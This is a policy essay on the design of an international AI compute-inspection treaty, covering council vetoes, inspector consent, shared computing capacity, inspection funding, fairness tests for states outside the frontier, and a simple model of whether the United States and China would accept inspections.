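MIRI's November text lets the United States and China veto challenge inspections of themselves. An agreement that gives a state this veto in return for accepting inspections allows it to refuse the ones that matter most.

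A state can have influence without the power to block its own inspection. On a council of 15, the Chemical Weapons Convention's three-quarters rule would require twelve votes to stop a challenge inspection, and the accused state couldn't vote. Similarly, the Chicago Convention bars members of the civil aviation council from voting on disputes to which they are a party. The IAEA's Statute has no such rule, so a Board member can vote on its own case.

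Drafters might still give the frontier states a veto over something else, such as the budget or the training threshold. A state with a veto over the threshold can eventually make it useless by blocking the reductions needed as algorithms improve, even though the veto doesn't stop any visit.

Giving states a say over who inspects them is safer. The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general refers the matter to the Board. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets states reject proposed inspectors, but only before they receive notice of a visit. With similar rules, the United States could keep a suspected Chinese intelligence officer out of a data centre in Texas without blocking the inspection.

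Host states might be offered a seat without a vote. The IAEA tried this in the early 1960s, when its members repeatedly failed to elect an African candidate to a contested seat. According to Mayhew, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part with every right except voting, and some Board members called this "second-class membership". Malaysia would probably see a non-voting seat the same way if its site were larger than those of several voting members.

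### Chips, models and technical help

Most states would get neither a reserved seat nor many inspectors, but they would still be accepting a limit on what they could build later and would want something in return. Article IV of the NPT offers such states a return in the nuclear case. It recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. States in a position to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

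The IAEA provides part of that help. A country that wants to set up a radiotherapy centre, for example, can ask for equipment, training and experts. Under Article XI of the Statute, the recipient must promise not to use the assistance for military purposes, and the relevant safeguards apply to the project. The Board must weigh the special needs of poorer regions when it approves projects. If a state breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the equipment back. Many countries have gained medical, agricultural and scientific benefits this way.

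The promise has also disappointed many of them. Article IV sets no amount of help, and the agency's main fund for technical help relies on voluntary contributions, whereas members must pay for safeguards as part of their dues. Supplier countries have restricted exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology because it can also produce material for bombs. Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its enrichment programme.

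In 2008 the main suppliers agreed to sell civil nuclear technology to India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states that had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material could reasonably ask what they had gained in return.

AI proposals contain similar bargains. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which is modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stayed out. In Belfield's plan, the reward for compliance is access to chips. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join by offering security, as well as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

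An AI agreement could improve on Article IV by stating how much computing capacity the parties will share. They could, for example, set aside 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, about 320,000 H100-equivalents, for 100 countries that have little of their own. Each country would get 3,200, roughly twice the capacity of Denmark's Gefion supercomputer. The inspectors who count the chips could also check whether the owners had provided the promised capacity.

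The shared capacity is large enough to be dangerous. At 40 per cent utilisation, 3,200 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days, so under a cap at that level they would need as much inspection as any other cluster. Remote access helps because the chips stay in a monitored data centre and the recipient needs only a connection. But the host can cut that connection during a trade dispute, leaving a health ministry that relied on it with no substitute. Giving recipients their own hardware makes them more independent but makes inspection harder.

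Access to finished models through an online service is cheaper to provide and easy to withdraw. Handing over the weights gives the recipient lasting control, and nobody can take them back after a violation, whereas the IAEA can at least try to recover equipment. Training and technical help are less risky if they focus on using existing models, keeping chip registers or testing systems for safety. The parties should agree in advance on what counts as permitted use. Otherwise a government that wants to train a model in its own language may believe it has a right to do so, while the supplier thinks it is starting a forbidden project.

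### Who pays the inspectors

The inspected state, all parties or chip owners could pay for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has chemical weapons pays for their destruction and, unless the council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who verify it. Under Article XIV of the IAEA's Statute, all members share the cost of safeguards on a scale guided by UN dues.

These methods would produce very different bills for AI inspection. If an inspectorate cost $500 million a year, which is only a guess, spreading that over the world's 32 million H100-equivalents would come to about $16 each a year, or 0.05 per cent of an H100's 2025 price. The table compares such a charge with the current UN scale, under which the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent.

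| Payer | Charge on computing capacity | UN scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $360 million | $110 million |
| China | $50 million | $100 million |
| All others | $90 million | $290 million |

The United States would pay $250 million a year less under the UN scale than under the charge on capacity, so the scale is itself a benefit for the most heavily inspected state. China would pay twice as much. Other countries would pay more than three times as much in total, though most of their money would go towards inspecting American sites.

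A charge on capacity seems fairer, and $16 a year is too little to persuade many owners to hide a chip that costs thousands. But if the United States stopped paying, the inspectorate would lose nearly three-quarters of its income, compared with a little over a fifth under the UN scale. The IAEA suspends the vote of a member that owes two years' contributions, but suspending a vote wouldn't replace the lost income in the meantime.

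A workable compromise would have operators pay for the monitoring equipment at their own sites and fund inspectors' salaries from a common budget, with no state contributing more than about a quarter of that budget. States with no large sites could pay a token amount. Poorer host states may need help paying for the equipment, since a bill for sensors could add to the doubts they had about joining.

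### Does privilege secure participation?

The argument for giving some states privileges is that an AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out more than four-fifths of recent computing capacity. If a reserved seat persuades them to join, other states give up little compared with what they would lose by having no agreement. The IAEA's founders reasoned in a similar way. The Statute could not take effect until 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, argued that producers deserved representation because there would be no agency without them.

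India replied in 1956 that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, this would create a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. Such an advantage can last for decades. In 1986 the ILO's members adopted an amendment to abolish the ten reserved seats, but it was still not in force in spring 2026. It needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten states that hold those seats, so those states can keep their privilege by not ratifying.

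Reserved seats also seem unlikely to keep powerful states in an organisation. The United States left the ILO in 1977 despite having one, and returned in 1980. Russia stayed in both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the civil aviation organisation after losing council elections. These cases suggest that a seat may matter less to a state's decision than negotiators assume, and that negotiators shouldn't offer a permanent one in return for participation. They don't show that a frontier state would accept AI inspections without special rights, because those inspections would reach much further into its most valuable industry.

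Reserved seats could instead expire after six years unless two-thirds of the parties voted to renew them. The states holding them would then need the other parties' support to keep their privilege, unlike at the ILO, where the other states have spent forty years trying to persuade the holders to give it up.

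## Would states outside the frontier accept the clause?

Most governments would never hold a reserved seat, but an AI agreement still needs some of them. Inspectors couldn't enter some of the largest data centres outside the two frontier states unless Malaysia and the UAE joined, and a cap on training would leave room for a new frontier developer if India or France stayed out. These governments are likely to insist that the clause be non-discriminatory. India has stayed out of the NPT for more than fifty years because it considers the treaty discriminatory, although nearly every other state has joined.

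### What NPT members complain about

The NPT's parties meet every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as a line in the draft saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on criticism of Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons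 of mass destruction.

The NPT's division of states into two classes does not seem to have caused these failures. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman 2026) points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. And in 2015 and 2022, the government that blocked agreement belonged to the class exempt from inspections.

The damage from the inequality was less visible. An early draft in 2026 would have had the nuclear-weapon states present reports on their own conduct for open discussion in every review cycle. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an account of the last day, Elbahtimy (2026) describes how the final draft limited this to the next cycle, dropped the discussion and moved the reports to a private session. Many other delegations suspected that the nuclear-armed states had lobbied for the changes. By the end, Elbahtimy writes, many of the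 treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the document passed.

Indonesia spoke at the conference for the Non-Aligned Movement, which has 118 mostly developing member countries according to RRI's *Indonesia Urges Nuclear Disarmament After NPT Deadlock* (2026). The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards, which would extend the existing duty to every state. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Verification* (2025) also proposed a standing committee to verify disarmament, which would check only the states with weapons to give up. South Africa (2026) told the conference that "double standards" undermine the treaty, and asked it not to place a disproportionate burden of transparency on states without nuclear weapons. These governments object to status-based duties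 that exempt the strongest states, but a duty that fell only on the strongest might suit them well.

The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025) lists more practical grievances. The group's members object to turning voluntary measures into legal duties, to leaks of confidential information that states give the IAEA, and to suppliers' restrictions on exports of nuclear technology even to countries that have accepted comprehensive inspection. They also want the agency to respect differences in what its member states must pay.

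The treaty has lasted despite all this. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls its record on non-proliferation impressive by historical standards, with far fewer nuclear-armed states than analysts in the 1960s thought possible. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. NTI's *Risky Business* accepts that confidence erodes when the bargain looks one-sided, but denies that the treaty is doomed.

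An unequal treaty can therefore keep its members for half a century, but getting them to accept new obligations is much harder. Brazil, for example, has for years declined to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Such refusals would hurt an AI agreement more than they have hurt the NPT, because a compute threshold has to come down as algorithms improve, and each reduction brings in more sites and probably more states. Resentful members could block the reductions without withdrawing.

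### Five checks

"Non-discriminatory" can mean several things, so a drafter would do better to replace it with checks that others can repeat. The simplest check is to swap two countries' names, such as China and Chile, throughout the text and its annexes. If anyone's duties, exemptions or inspectors change, the same rule does not apply to everyone. MIRI's November text fails this check because the swap would give Chile a veto on the council and the right to send an inspector to approve other countries' training runs.

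The same rule can still burden small sites far more than large ones. Suppose every covered site must employ one full-time official to deal with inspectors. Denmark's Gefion supercomputer has about a thousandth of the computing capacity of the American site Colossus 2, so the official would cost Gefion about a thousand times as much per unit of capacity. Drafters can calculate this cost for the largest, median and smallest covered sites. If the smallest pays hundreds of times as much per chip as the largest, the duty should vary with size, as inspection already does under nuclear safeguards.

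A training cap also affects states unequally. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but allowed continued use of existing models, American and Chinese companies could still use the models they had already trained above that limit, while a Brazilian laboratory could not lawfully train one. The drafter should therefore compare the models each party could operate once the agreement took effect, as well as those it could train. Giving other parties access to the older models would narrow the gap but also spread any dangers those models pose.

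The third check is whether a state outside the frontier has a lawful path to it. The drafter picks a state with no frontier developer and lists every step it would have to take before it could train models as large as any party is allowed to train. The NPT offers no such path to nuclear weapons, because the qualifying date is in the past. In an AI agreement, a path that depends on a competitor's consent should also fail the check. If an Indian training run needed approval from both the United States and China, for example, either rival could block it.

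The path also has to be affordable. At 40 per cent utilisation and 2025 prices, a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s, which cost roughly $30 million. A month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 100,000, which cost roughly $3 billion. Nearly any government could train up to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a few dozen at most would spend what a cap of 10²⁶ requires. A strict cap is in this respect more equal than a loose one, because it gives a latecomer much less to catch up with, provided that the older models don't keep the leaders far ahead.

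The drafter can check whether states outside the frontier have a say by listing every way the threshold might change and whose agreement each change requires. These states should be able to put a change to a vote, and to block one if enough of them object. Under the November text they can only recommend amendments. The list should include informal changes. For example, the drafter should specify that a government that agrees to host a trial of a new sensor has no duty to keep the sensor afterward. This would answer the Non-Aligned complaint about voluntary measures.

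Last, the drafter checks whether states get a return for the burden by comparing the verbs, deadlines and penalties in the inspection duty with those in the promised benefit. A duty to open a site within 24 hours, in exchange for a promise to "endeavour to facilitate" access to chips, is a poor trade. Brazil (2026) told the NPT conference that the central test of any such meeting is whether states keep and advance their past disarmament commitments. The United Nations reported that after the conference Izumi Nakamitsu, its disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless.

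In return for accepting the clause, states outside the frontier could receive a promise that nobody will attack any site where inspectors have found no violation. This would require almost nothing of the states making the promise. In 2026, Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities it had opened to inspectors. A government that gives inspectors the location and layout of its data centres will want some assurance that nobody will use that information to choose targets. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. A similar promise in an AI agreement would be compatible even with MIRI's texts, which allow force only against an attempt to build superintelligence.

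### Scoring three designs

The table applies these checks to three designs. In the first, only the United States and China accept a cap and inspectors. In the second, every party accepts a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and must open sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the third, the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the inspection threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, roughly as in MIRI's drafts.

| Check | Named states | High threshold | Low threshold |
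|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for all | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Similar effects | Fails, in favour of outsiders | Partly passes; some hosts open sites that mainly serve foreigners | Fails; the smallest sites bear most per chip |
| Lawful path to the frontier | Passes; outsiders have no cap | Partly passes; the path is open but very expensive | Passes, if no rival has to approve each run |
| Voice in changing the rule | Fails; outsiders aren't parties | Depends on the council | Depends on the council |
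| Return for the burden | Outsiders bear no burden | The agreement owes it to a few hosts | The agreement owes it to perhaps 100 states |

Many of these governments may like a duty on named states best, even though that design fails the most checks. It discriminates only against the two richest parties in the field and requires nothing of anyone else. Whether it stays attractive depends on how much these governments mind having no vote, because the United States and China could later agree between themselves to loosen the cap, and a government that had signed nothing would have no way to object.

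Neither threshold settles how much say states would have in the council's decisions. The question is more pressing with a low threshold, because those decisions would apply to a hundred states. A drafter who chooses a low threshold for technical reasons, such as the danger of scattered training, should expect to offer the states it covers more votes and more benefits in return.

### What governments have signed on AI

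The texts governments have endorsed so far are mainly about inclusion and access. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies including Brazil, India and China, adopted a declaration on AI governance. In it they called for developing countries to take part in decisions about AI, according to Inter Press Service's *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South*. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries". The article also cites a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of a sample of AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries, all in the Global North, belonged to every one.

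In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi. A year earlier, only 58 had endorsed a statement at the Paris summit, and the United States was not among them. Nawar's opinion article *Global AI governance at a crossroads* attributes the change in the American position to the text, because the New Delhi declaration was strictly voluntary, while Washington saw the Paris statement as an opening to binding global rules. If that is right, the higher number of endorsements is weak evidence that a binding inspection clause would attract as many.

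The UN invited all 193 member states to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that an agreement offering only safety would leave out many governments' first priority, though the ranking doesn't mean that they oppose inspection.

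None of these three efforts created a duty to admit inspectors, and a negotiator can learn little from them about how any government would vote on one. Statements on AI within the NPT, where inspections are routine, don't help much either. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025) collects what delegations said at a 2025 preparatory meeting. Brazil, Indonesia and the African Group all raised AI, but they were worried about its use in nuclear weapons systems, not training runs.

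National rules come a little closer to accepting the clause. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korea's AI law uses about 10²⁶ FLOP as one reference point for advanced systems, that Brazil has also passed an AI law, and that the Emirati company G42 has a framework with closer checks as a model's capabilities grow. A government that writes a compute threshold into its own law has accepted FLOP as a reasonable measure, but it has not agreed to let foreign inspectors count them.

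Both frontier states are recruiting partners. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and mineral supplies, has 24 signatories, including Chile, Kazakhstan and the EU. While the two compete, a government that dislikes one side's terms can turn to the other. That bargaining power would shrink if Washington and Beijing backed the same inspection clause, so smaller states have a reason to settle early what they would get in return for accepting it.

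### Host states

Governments outside the frontier differ in what they can do in AI and in what they want from its governance. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts the countries of the Global South into four types on this basis. Most members of the African Union put development first. The members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, balance competing sets of rules. India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have the means to shape rules that protect their own autonomy. Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work through regional bodies and the UN.

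States' interests in an inspection clause don't line up with these types. The UAE has more in common with Malaysia than with Brazil if most of its large sites serve foreign customers, and France and South Korea, which the typology doesn't cover, have interests like India's. A state can also belong to two groups, as the UAE does when it trains its own models in the same data halls it rents out.

If the duty falls only on named states, a host state outside the list has no obligations and may win business from developers who dislike inspectors. The gain may not last, because frontier states that saw their own companies, or each other's, moving to Johor or Abu Dhabi could extend the duty to those sites or cut off the supply of chips. Chip supplies can be cut off quickly, as the American export rule of November 2026 showed when it added licence requirements for Malaysia.

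A high threshold obliges hosts to admit inspectors, and their main loss would be customers. Malaysia's Nusajaya site has perhaps 325,000 H100-equivalents. If each rents for $2 an hour, which is a guess, the site brings in about $5.7 billion a year when full. Losing 5 per cent of that to a country without inspectors would cost the site about $285 million, while an inspection charge of $16 per H100-equivalent would cost it about $5 million. Hosts should therefore care far more about whether competing hosts must accept inspections than about who pays for them.

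For that reason a large host may prefer a lower threshold. If the trigger is 100,000 chips, a neighbour can offer a site with 90,000 and advertise that it has no inspectors. A trigger of 10,000 would prevent this unless the neighbour stayed out of the agreement. Lowering the threshold further would gain the host little, because few foreign developers would choose a country just to avoid inspection of a 16-chip cluster.

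Inspection could also help a host country suspected of chip smuggling. Malaysia's government can't easily show where every imported chip went. A register checked by inspectors would help it answer smuggling accusations or find the smugglers. But that answer is useful only if the supplier accepts it. In the nuclear case, the Non-Aligned states complain that countries under full inspection still face export restrictions. A Malaysian negotiator would therefore want the agreement to say that a site in good standing qualifies for chips.

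### Middle powers with ambitions

The cap threatens India, Brazil, France and South Korea more than the inspections do. If only the United States and China accepted limits, these four could continue AI development without them and might catch up for the first time. India's largest announced campus could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. This advantage would probably end as soon as one of the four used it, because neither frontier state would keep to its limits while a third state overtook it. A middle power might still prefer a few years without limits to a treaty that bound it from the start.

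If the cap applies to every state, the same governments have reason to want an inspection trigger that doesn't name particular states. India objected to the NPT because the treaty permanently classed it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and a clause based on computing activity can't fix a state's class in that way. India already accepts inspectors at nuclear facilities that it has listed itself, which helped it gain access to nuclear trade in 2008. It might well accept similar inspections at listed data centres above a threshold in return for chips. It would be much less likely to open every university cluster, or to let the inspectors' findings go to Beijing unfiltered, as they would under the November text.

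Brazil has shown that a country can resist one kind of inspection and welcome another. In 1991, Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities as equals, through a joint agency that still exists. Neither had joined the NPT at the time, though both did later in the decade. Similar regional inspectorates might make an AI clause easier to accept in South America or Southeast Asia, although two friendly neighbours could agree to overlook each other's violations.

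South Korea would find a high threshold familiar, since its law already refers to 10²⁶ FLOP. It also has unusual leverage, because Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. An agreement that tracked chips from the factory would need South Korea's cooperation whether or not the country ever trained a frontier model.

As a nuclear-weapon state with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, France already has privileges that India and Brazil lack. It might argue for neutral rules in AI, where it isn't one of the two leaders, and still welcome the permanent council seat that MIRI's website draft would give it. A negotiator shouldn't assume that a government outside the frontier objects to all privileges.

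All four would dislike a low threshold more than a high one, because it would require their research institutes and start-ups to declare clusters and planned runs. That information would be valuable to American and Chinese competitors. Confidentiality rules would therefore matter as much to them as the threshold, and they could cite the Non-Aligned states' experience of leaks from the IAEA.

### States with almost no AI compute

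Most other governments could join an agreement with a high threshold at little cost. They have no site to open to inspectors, they would pay a token share of the costs, and they would get a vote and perhaps a share of computing capacity. A duty on named states would cost them even less, but would give them neither the vote nor the computing capacity.

States outside the frontier have something to lose if the threshold is low, because even a country with a single university cluster would have to keep a register and receive inspectors. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that only 13 African countries had introduced AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, so many countries have no office that could do this work. Cai and Guan recommend phased obligations for countries with little capacity. In an inspection clause, this could mean one short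 declaration a year until a state passes, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents, with visits only if the declaration looks wrong. Experience with nuclear safeguards has shown that such relief can go too far, so even the short declaration should give inspectors enough information to notice a cluster that has appeared since the previous declaration.

These states also want fairly concrete things in return. Cai and Guan expect countries in the Global South to cooperate on particular issues, such as the price of computing power, open models and data in local languages, rather than act as a bloc. They argue that being a signatory matters less than being able to evaluate models, regulate what the state buys and get access to computers. That emphasis fits China's own offer of practical cooperation, and Cai and Guan presented their work at China's main AI conference, but it also agrees with what governments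 told the UN.

National law could prevent a state from using a poorly designed benefit. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, note that Nigeria requires certain data to stay in the country. A Nigerian hospital might therefore be unable to process patient records on shared chips in a foreign data centre, however well inspectors monitored the site. The parties would have to place some of the shared capacity in Nigeria, or supply finished models that run on the hospital's own machines.

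### Whose risk, and whose rules?

Effoduh and Mudeyi belong to a school of legal scholars who hold that international law tends to preserve colonial hierarchies. They argue that a few powers write the rules for AI and African states must then adapt to them, much as colonies once received foreign legal codes. They especially distrust claims of technological neutrality, which they think help developers avoid responsibility. Okolo and Raji, whose case is less sweeping, describe a cycle in which the countries with the most computing power, talent and investment also dominate rule-writing. They recommend meaningful participation and redistributing resources to break it.

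Much of this criticism concerns data, labour and biased systems, which chip inspections would not address, but the part about neutral rules does apply. A threshold that treats Chad and the United States alike does little to reassure Chad if the United States chose the number after building its own models. Publishing the calculation behind the threshold would let other governments dispute it, but few of them have the specialists to do so. A technical adviser paid from the common budget and answerable to the states without large clusters would help those states challenge the calculation.

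The criticism fits a duty on the frontier states much less well, because powerful states would be opening their buildings to inspection while countries at the periphery watched. Those countries have good reason to want this, since they bear the risks of frontier AI without controlling any of it. GCSP lists four dangers that governments with very different political systems recognise: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. An engineered pathogen would spread beyond the country that trained the model, and would probably do more harm in a state with a weak health service. South Africa made a similar point at the NPT conference, where it said that nuclear risks affect the security of all states.

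States without frontier AI may even gain more from inspections than the frontier states do. The United States can learn something about Chinese data centres from satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Ghana can't, and without inspectors it has to believe what the American and Chinese governments and their companies choose to announce.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, Ghana would be safer if American and Chinese sites admitted inspectors, whether or not Ghana signed. The shared danger gives states a reason to want the agreement to exist but little reason to accept duties under it. States with little compute could reasonably leave the work to others unless membership brought something they couldn't get from outside. Second, many of them face more immediate problems, such as lost jobs and dependence on foreign suppliers, that inspections wouldn't help solve.

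Membership could give states outside the frontier information, but not under MIRI's November text, which would leave them relying on assurances from the two states they most need to check. A drafter could instead require the inspectorate to send all parties the same findings on the same day, stating whether each frontier state's declared sites had passed. The findings would need to omit the underlying records, because the Non-Aligned states want their own secrets kept and the frontier states would insist on the same protection. The IAEA already works roughly this way, reporting yearly conclusions about each group of states while keeping the details of their facilities confidential.

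## Would the United States and China bind themselves?

Inspectors can report on American and Chinese data centres only if the United States and China let them in, and neither government has agreed to that. Their leaders met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which is much less than a treaty with inspections. Whether they would go further depends on whether each expects the other to comply, what inspectors would learn, who would lose a lead, what third states would do, and whether each government could get consent at home.

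### What each government would weigh

Most American discussions begin with doubt that China would comply. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because if the United States paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too. She thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

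Inspections would provide some of that confidence, but they would also reveal secrets, chiefly American training methods and the output of China's chip factories. Suspicion of theft makes inspections harder to discuss. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation. In April 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", and American negotiators would have to justify to that committee any proposal to let Chinese officials into a data centre.

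Cryptography might reduce how much inspections reveal. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without showing the data. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights. Writers in both countries want the same kind of tool, which is encouraging. But a proof about declared data can't show that a government declared all its chips, so someone would still have to count them.

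The two governments also have different positions to protect. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, which cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, American companies have a narrow lead in frontier models and dominate advanced chips, while Chinese companies are arguably ahead in industrial use and in adoption across the Global South. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because the Chinese government could use powerful AI for repression and to change the balance of power. Anyone who accepts this will oppose limits that let China catch up, but might welcome one that preserves the current American lead.

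Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Chan (2026) describes a Chinese effort that runs from chips to applications. If he is right, a cap on the largest training runs would be a smaller sacrifice for Beijing than for Washington, and Beijing would care more about getting chips. This is one scholar's reading, though, and Chinese policy could change as models improve.

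Both governments would also worry that third states could catch up while a cap held the two of them back, and each would suspect the other of moving forbidden work to a friendly country.

### A rule for accepting inspection

A simple rule with invented numbers shows how these concerns trade off. Suppose that a government accepts inspection when

p × V > D,

where *V* is the value it places on the rival's restraint, *p* is the chance that inspectors catch cheating, and *D* is the cost of what they learn about its own sites. In other words, *p* must be greater than *D* / *V*.

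Suppose the leading state values its rival's restraint at 60 points, because the rival is behind anyway, and would lose 30 from disclosure, because it has methods worth copying. It accepts inspection only if the chance of catching cheating is above 50 per cent. The trailing state values the leader's restraint at 80, because the gap stops growing, and would lose only 20 from disclosure, so it accepts if that chance is above 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, only the trailing state accepts.

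The rule leaves out what a state gives up by limiting its own training. If that loss is *R*, the condition becomes p × V > D + R. *R* might be 15 for the leader, which gives up extending its lead, and 30 for the other state, which can no longer catch up. Training in third countries reduces *V*. If a quarter of the benefit disappears because somebody there trains the forbidden model instead, *V* falls to 45 for the leader and 60 for the state behind.

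| Minimum chance of catching cheating | State ahead | State behind |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 50% | 25% |
| Third states remove a quarter of the benefit | 67% | 33% |
| Own restraint has a cost | 75% | 63% |
| Both | 100% | 83% |

In the last row the leader always refuses, because it would require a chance of detection above 100 per cent. Covering third states brings the minimum it requires back down to 75 per cent, even if the inspectors get no better at detecting violations.

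The result depends heavily on *V*. A government that thought its rival's next model might escape human control and kill people everywhere could put *V* at 300 instead of 60. The leader would then need only a 20 per cent chance of catching cheating, with third states and its own restraint both counted. It would need an even lower chance if it feared its own models equally, because it would lose little by stopping them. I think much of the disagreement about whether such a treaty is realistic comes from different estimates of *V*. People who see AI mainly as a contest between two powers will think the treaty is bad for the leader, but those who share the fears of MIRI's researchers will find almost any inspection worthwhile.

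The rule can make inspection look more useful than it is, because satellites and spies already catch some cheating and only the improvement should count. If American intelligence agencies would catch 30 per cent of Chinese violations on their own, inspectors would have to raise that to more than 80 per cent to satisfy even the simple rule. A government with excellent spies may therefore see less reason to open its own sites. Timing also matters, because if inspectors prove in June that the rival trained a forbidden model in March, the rival still has the model.

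Nobody can supply a reliable value for *p*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on a single study for its claim that outsiders can detect a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents. It doesn't examine in depth how a government could hide such a site, and it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. It also says that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical ones do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a large group led from Oxford, is more optimistic and considers many kinds of agreement verifiable, although some would need major investment first.

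### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The Biden administration held talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by a US president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). He and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, the first such talks under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Only Beijing announced this as a formal outcome of the summit, and Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* came out.

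The two sides explained the talks differently. ChinaFile's introduction suggests that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed American officials. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. They also expected more American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

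On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen them. China didn't say at the time whether it accepted the proposal.

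It accepted part of it within a week. Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. Its seventh item sets up a channel between the two countries for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

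The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel as the Chinese list but uses a different term for their subject. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese list, published the same weekend, uses "AI" throughout. This difference is small, but a treaty would have to define its subject.

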